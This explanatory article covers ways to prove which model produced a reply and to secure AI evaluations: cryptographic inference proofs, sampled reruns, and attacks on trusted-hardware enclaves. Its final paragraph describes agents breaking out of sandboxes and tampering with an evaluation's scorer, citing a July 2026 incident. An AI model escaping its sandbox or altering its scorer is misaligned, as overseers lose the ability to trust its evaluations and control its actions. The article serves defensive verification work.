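A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of model weights. After the model replies to a prompt, the provider's software generates a proof that the committed model produces that reply. The checker needs the commitment, prompt, reply and proof, but not the weights or a GPU.

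The software does this by turning the model's calculation into equations between polynomials. If every step is correct, a certain combination of these polynomials is zero everywhere. If any step is wrong, the combination is a nonzero polynomial, which is very unlikely to equal zero at a random point. For a polynomial in n variables, with no variable raised above the first power, the probability is at most

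n / |F|

where |F| is the number of values that each variable can take. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses about 2¹²⁴ values for this part of the proof, so checking one random point can stand in for checking billions of steps. A complete proof combines many such tests, and Solberg calculates an overall error of about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt.

These equations need exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference rounds fractions, and the order in which it does so can vary. Both leading systems therefore produce proofs for an integer version of the model.

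Progress has been fast. zkLLM, a 2024 system cited in *DiFR* (2025), needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in any of these experiments. It has 400 billion parameters, but only about 17 billion are active for each token. That same month, Solberg published Sable, which handles smaller models but longer texts.

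| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with inference | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
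| Checked by default | One token of the reply | Every token, the random choices and where the reply ends |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines. FlashProve's overhead compares GPU time with that of standard software running the original kind of arithmetic, while Sable's overhead compares proving with running the integer model in Solberg's own software.

Sable suits only open-weight models, because each proof reveals a little about the weights and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. FlashProve avoids this leak, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture and works only for models that, like Maverick, use only part of their network for each token.

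Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's integer model at every token. A provider therefore can't count on proving a reply that its usual software has already produced. FlashProve also has a policy that accepts some deviations, but it gives weaker assurance. With Sable, the provider has to serve the integer model from the start. Two of Solberg's integer models scored 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points below the originals on MMLU, so a proved score applies to the integer model and may slightly understate the original's performance.

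A judge's verdict is also a model's reply, so an evaluator could prove both the answers and the grading. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 items, and the evaluated system and the judge each process 4,096 tokens per item. At Solberg's figures for a 32-billion-parameter model, the 2,000 proofs would cost about $128, take 51 hours on one GPU, and fill about 263 GiB. Anyone could then rerun the simple code that adds up the verdicts. But checkers need to see the prompts, so the test items couldn't be kept secret from them, as would be possible in an attested audit.

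Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid the integer model by proving a random sample of the ordinary calculations, within a tolerance for rounding. This weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Song's main test of a full reply used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### Rerunning a sample

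Anyone with the weights can check a run without an enclave or a proof by repeating part of it. The evaluator publishes hashes of all the replies and verdicts before an auditor chooses which ones to rerun. If 5% of them came from the wrong model, and a rerun always exposes a wrong one, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The evaluator must not be able to influence which parts of a model's calculation are proved. Song describes a system that proves random parts and could derive its selection from the provider's own data. A dishonest provider could then keep trying new selections until one missed the false parts, which Song says would take only 12.5 milliseconds. The selection therefore has to come from an outside source of randomness.

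Honest reruns can also differ unless both sides use deterministic inference. *TOPLOC* allows for this by comparing the model's internal values approximately. The provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of these values for every 32 tokens, and the checker recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint. Checking is faster than the original run because the checker already has the whole text and can process it in one pass. In its experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. According to MATS, a research training programme, one version of *DiFR* could distinguish 4-bit quantization from the original almost perfectly after two tokens.

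*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation further by checking only part of the calculation. The provider commits to all the internal values and then reveals a randomly chosen path through them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. However, the guarantee depends on the assumption that different models produce values far enough apart to distinguish, and the checker sees some of the weights.

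Most recomputation methods require the weights and the full prompt, and some also require the random seed. Song objects that customers of a closed model never have these. The objection doesn't apply to an open-weight judge. An evaluator can publish the judge's inputs and verdicts so that anyone can rerun the judge or, if they are private, give them to a single auditor. For such a judge, recomputation is probably the most worthwhile of these methods, although it can't show that the evaluated system wrote the answers.

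### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker fits a device between a memory module and its slot. Both work because current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, so patterns survive the encryption. Attackers could use TEE.fail to extract a key that Intel's attestation system depends on. Someone with such a key could sign false attestations that look genuine.

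Guarded data centres are the usual defence against these attacks, which are said to require physical access. That defence works when a neutral company owns the data centre, but a large AI developer may own the machines that run its evaluation and so have physical access to them. In that case, the audit could take place in someone else's data centre, or the hardware could sit in an enclosure that records attempts to open it.

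Guards don't help against attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors without touching the hardware. Users can reject attestations from hardware or software with known flaws, but only after someone discloses the flaw.

Even if the hardware is sound, readers have to trust its maker. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But every extra enclave receives a copy of the weights and test items, and a flaw in any one enclave could leak both. Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip maker, but they take much more computation.

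### Judges and tools outside the enclave

If a judge is available only through an API, an enclave can attest that the harness sent a request and received a particular verdict, but not which model produced it. To establish that, the judge's provider would have to run the model in its own enclave or supply proofs. Song points out that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so some providers may be unable to attest their existing systems. Without the provider's help, the evaluator can only run statistical tests on the API. The evaluator could instead load an open-weight judge into the enclave, which would also keep the test items from the judge's provider.

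Agent tasks raise a similar problem because agents often need websites, software repositories or other services. The enclave can't verify what those services return, and Song states that FlashProve-Next doesn't prove that outside tools' output is true. An evaluator can put copies of the necessary sites and packages inside the enclave, which makes the task less realistic but lets the attestation cover them. If the task requires live access, the enclave can record each response and include its hash in the signed statement. Auditors can then see what the agent received, but not whether it was true.

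An agent could also break out of its sandbox and alter the scorer in memory. The attestation would still show the original measurement, because the hardware measures the enclave's software only when it loads. Some agents in the July 2026 incident did break out of their containers. To keep the scorer out of reach, the evaluator can put it in a second enclave and have both enclaves sign the hash of the output that passes between them.
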